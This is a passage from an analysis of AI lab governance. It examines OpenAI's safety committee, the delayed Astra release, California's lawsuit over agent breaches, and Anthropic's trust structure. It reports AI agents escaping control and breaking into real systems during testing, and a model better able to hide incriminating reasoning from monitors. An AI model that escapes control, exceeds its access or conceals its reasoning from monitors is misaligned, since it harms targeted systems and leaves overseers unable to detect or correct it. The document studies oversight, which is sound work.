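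OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the newest models meant for release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. Another reason for caution was that OpenAI thought its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

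These steps were expensive. OpenAI presented the slowdown as the company's own decision, and neither this post nor the longer account of the breach mentions the SSC. The committee may have insisted on the pause in private, but managers may equally have chosen it themselves after a public embarrassment, while state officials were already asking questions.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the paused large run restarted on August 28, and by September 1 the company had decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later, having judged the safeguards sufficient. In OpenAI's tests, Astra respected security limits much better than the previous model. OpenAI also admits in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor, because it is better at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read and less likely to reveal incriminating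 information there.

The SSC's approval right should matter most for a release like this. The Preparedness Framework contained no safeguards for models at the Critical level, because OpenAI had meant to update it before any model reached that level. According to Not For Private Gain, the company had designated Astra as Critical without making the update. The SSC could have insisted that OpenAI finish the new rules before the release. It may have considered this and decided that the safeguards were good enough without them, or it may have asked for changes that are not publicly known. The safety overview does not mention a decision by the committee.

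### California sues the nonprofit too

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI's for-profit company and the OpenAI Foundation over the breach. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies and put growth ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

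The two sides give different accounts of how OpenAI discovered the breach. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself said that it learned what had happened from Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's blog post, its own monitoring alerted it to the breach, and it then notified Hugging Face. The difference matters for oversight because a company that depends on its victims to report an escape cannot keep its safety committee informed.

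No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had investigated openly, published a detailed report and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has found (The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). Anthropic and Meta have said their models also broke into real systems during tests.

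The same attorney general negotiated the 2025 memorandum that protects the SSC, but his suit relies on state public nuisance and unfair competition law. The memorandum also promises his office regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders, but he complains that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If a state official with subpoena powers has trouble getting an account of the incidents, a few part-time directors may too, although they have a contractual right of access that he lacks. If the case goes ahead, his lawyers could ask for the SSC's minutes, which would probably show what the committee knew.

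### Staff, information and separate directors

Not For Private Gain's review, published in September 2026, before the lawsuit, raises many of the same doubts. It found that the SSC has no known staff of its own. That fits Kolter's confirmation at the trial that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. The hires it has announced work mainly on grants and general operations. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. The review therefore rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with its promise to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs.

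The group campaigns for stronger oversight, and a lack of public evidence does not prove a lack of staff. The for-profit company's own safety researchers may prepare the committee's papers, which would help with the workload but make the committee depend on the people whose work it is meant to check. The workload could be large. A director who spent half a day on each of 80 escapes would need 40 working days, plus time to read the test results for new releases.

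OpenAI has clearly acted on only one of these needs, the need for separate directors. Paul Christiano was appointed on September 9, about six weeks before the deadline for a second nonprofit-only director. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum and suspects a public relations move. The timing does look reactive, but a committee without its own staff most needs experience like Christiano's in alignment research and in testing models for the US government. He remains an adviser at the government's AI testing centre, where he will take no part in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations.

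Christiano joined six days after Astra's release, so he had no vote on it. When the SSC considered Astra, Kolter was the one member known to sit only on the nonprofit's board. A later release that Kolter and Christiano both opposed would be a much better test of the committee, but outsiders would learn of their opposition only if someone published the vote.

The natural place for OpenAI to publish this information is its yearly report on its mission. Not For Private Gain expected the first report around late October 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December. The group wants the report to explain when and how the SSC delayed releases, what the committee heard about the escapes, and what money and staff it has, with figures that readers can compare from year to year. OpenAI could disclose most of this without helping competitors or hackers.

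### Anthropic's trust

There is even less evidence about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees reportedly get advance notice of launches and meet the company's leaders, and they reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of its Claude Mythos model. If so, they influenced a major launch even though they have no veto over releases.

An outsider cannot tell whether the trustees' encouragement changed anything without knowing what Anthropic had planned before they spoke. Managers may have already chosen a limited release, in which case the trustees only approved of it. If managers had wanted a general release and gave it up, the trust has real influence, but the managers may have been persuaded by the trustees' argument rather than by the trust's power to replace directors.

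That power is also weaker than a majority of board seats suggests. According to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, the trust directly elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders and other shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but cannot appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

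Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with their directors would have to go through the effort of removing them, and "may not be able to remove a majority". If the trustees had wanted a limited release of Mythos and the managers had refused, the trust's three directors would have needed a fourth vote to overrule them. If the seventh director had sided with the managers, the trustees would have needed either the nominating committee's permission to replace that director or the support of a director the founders had helped to elect.
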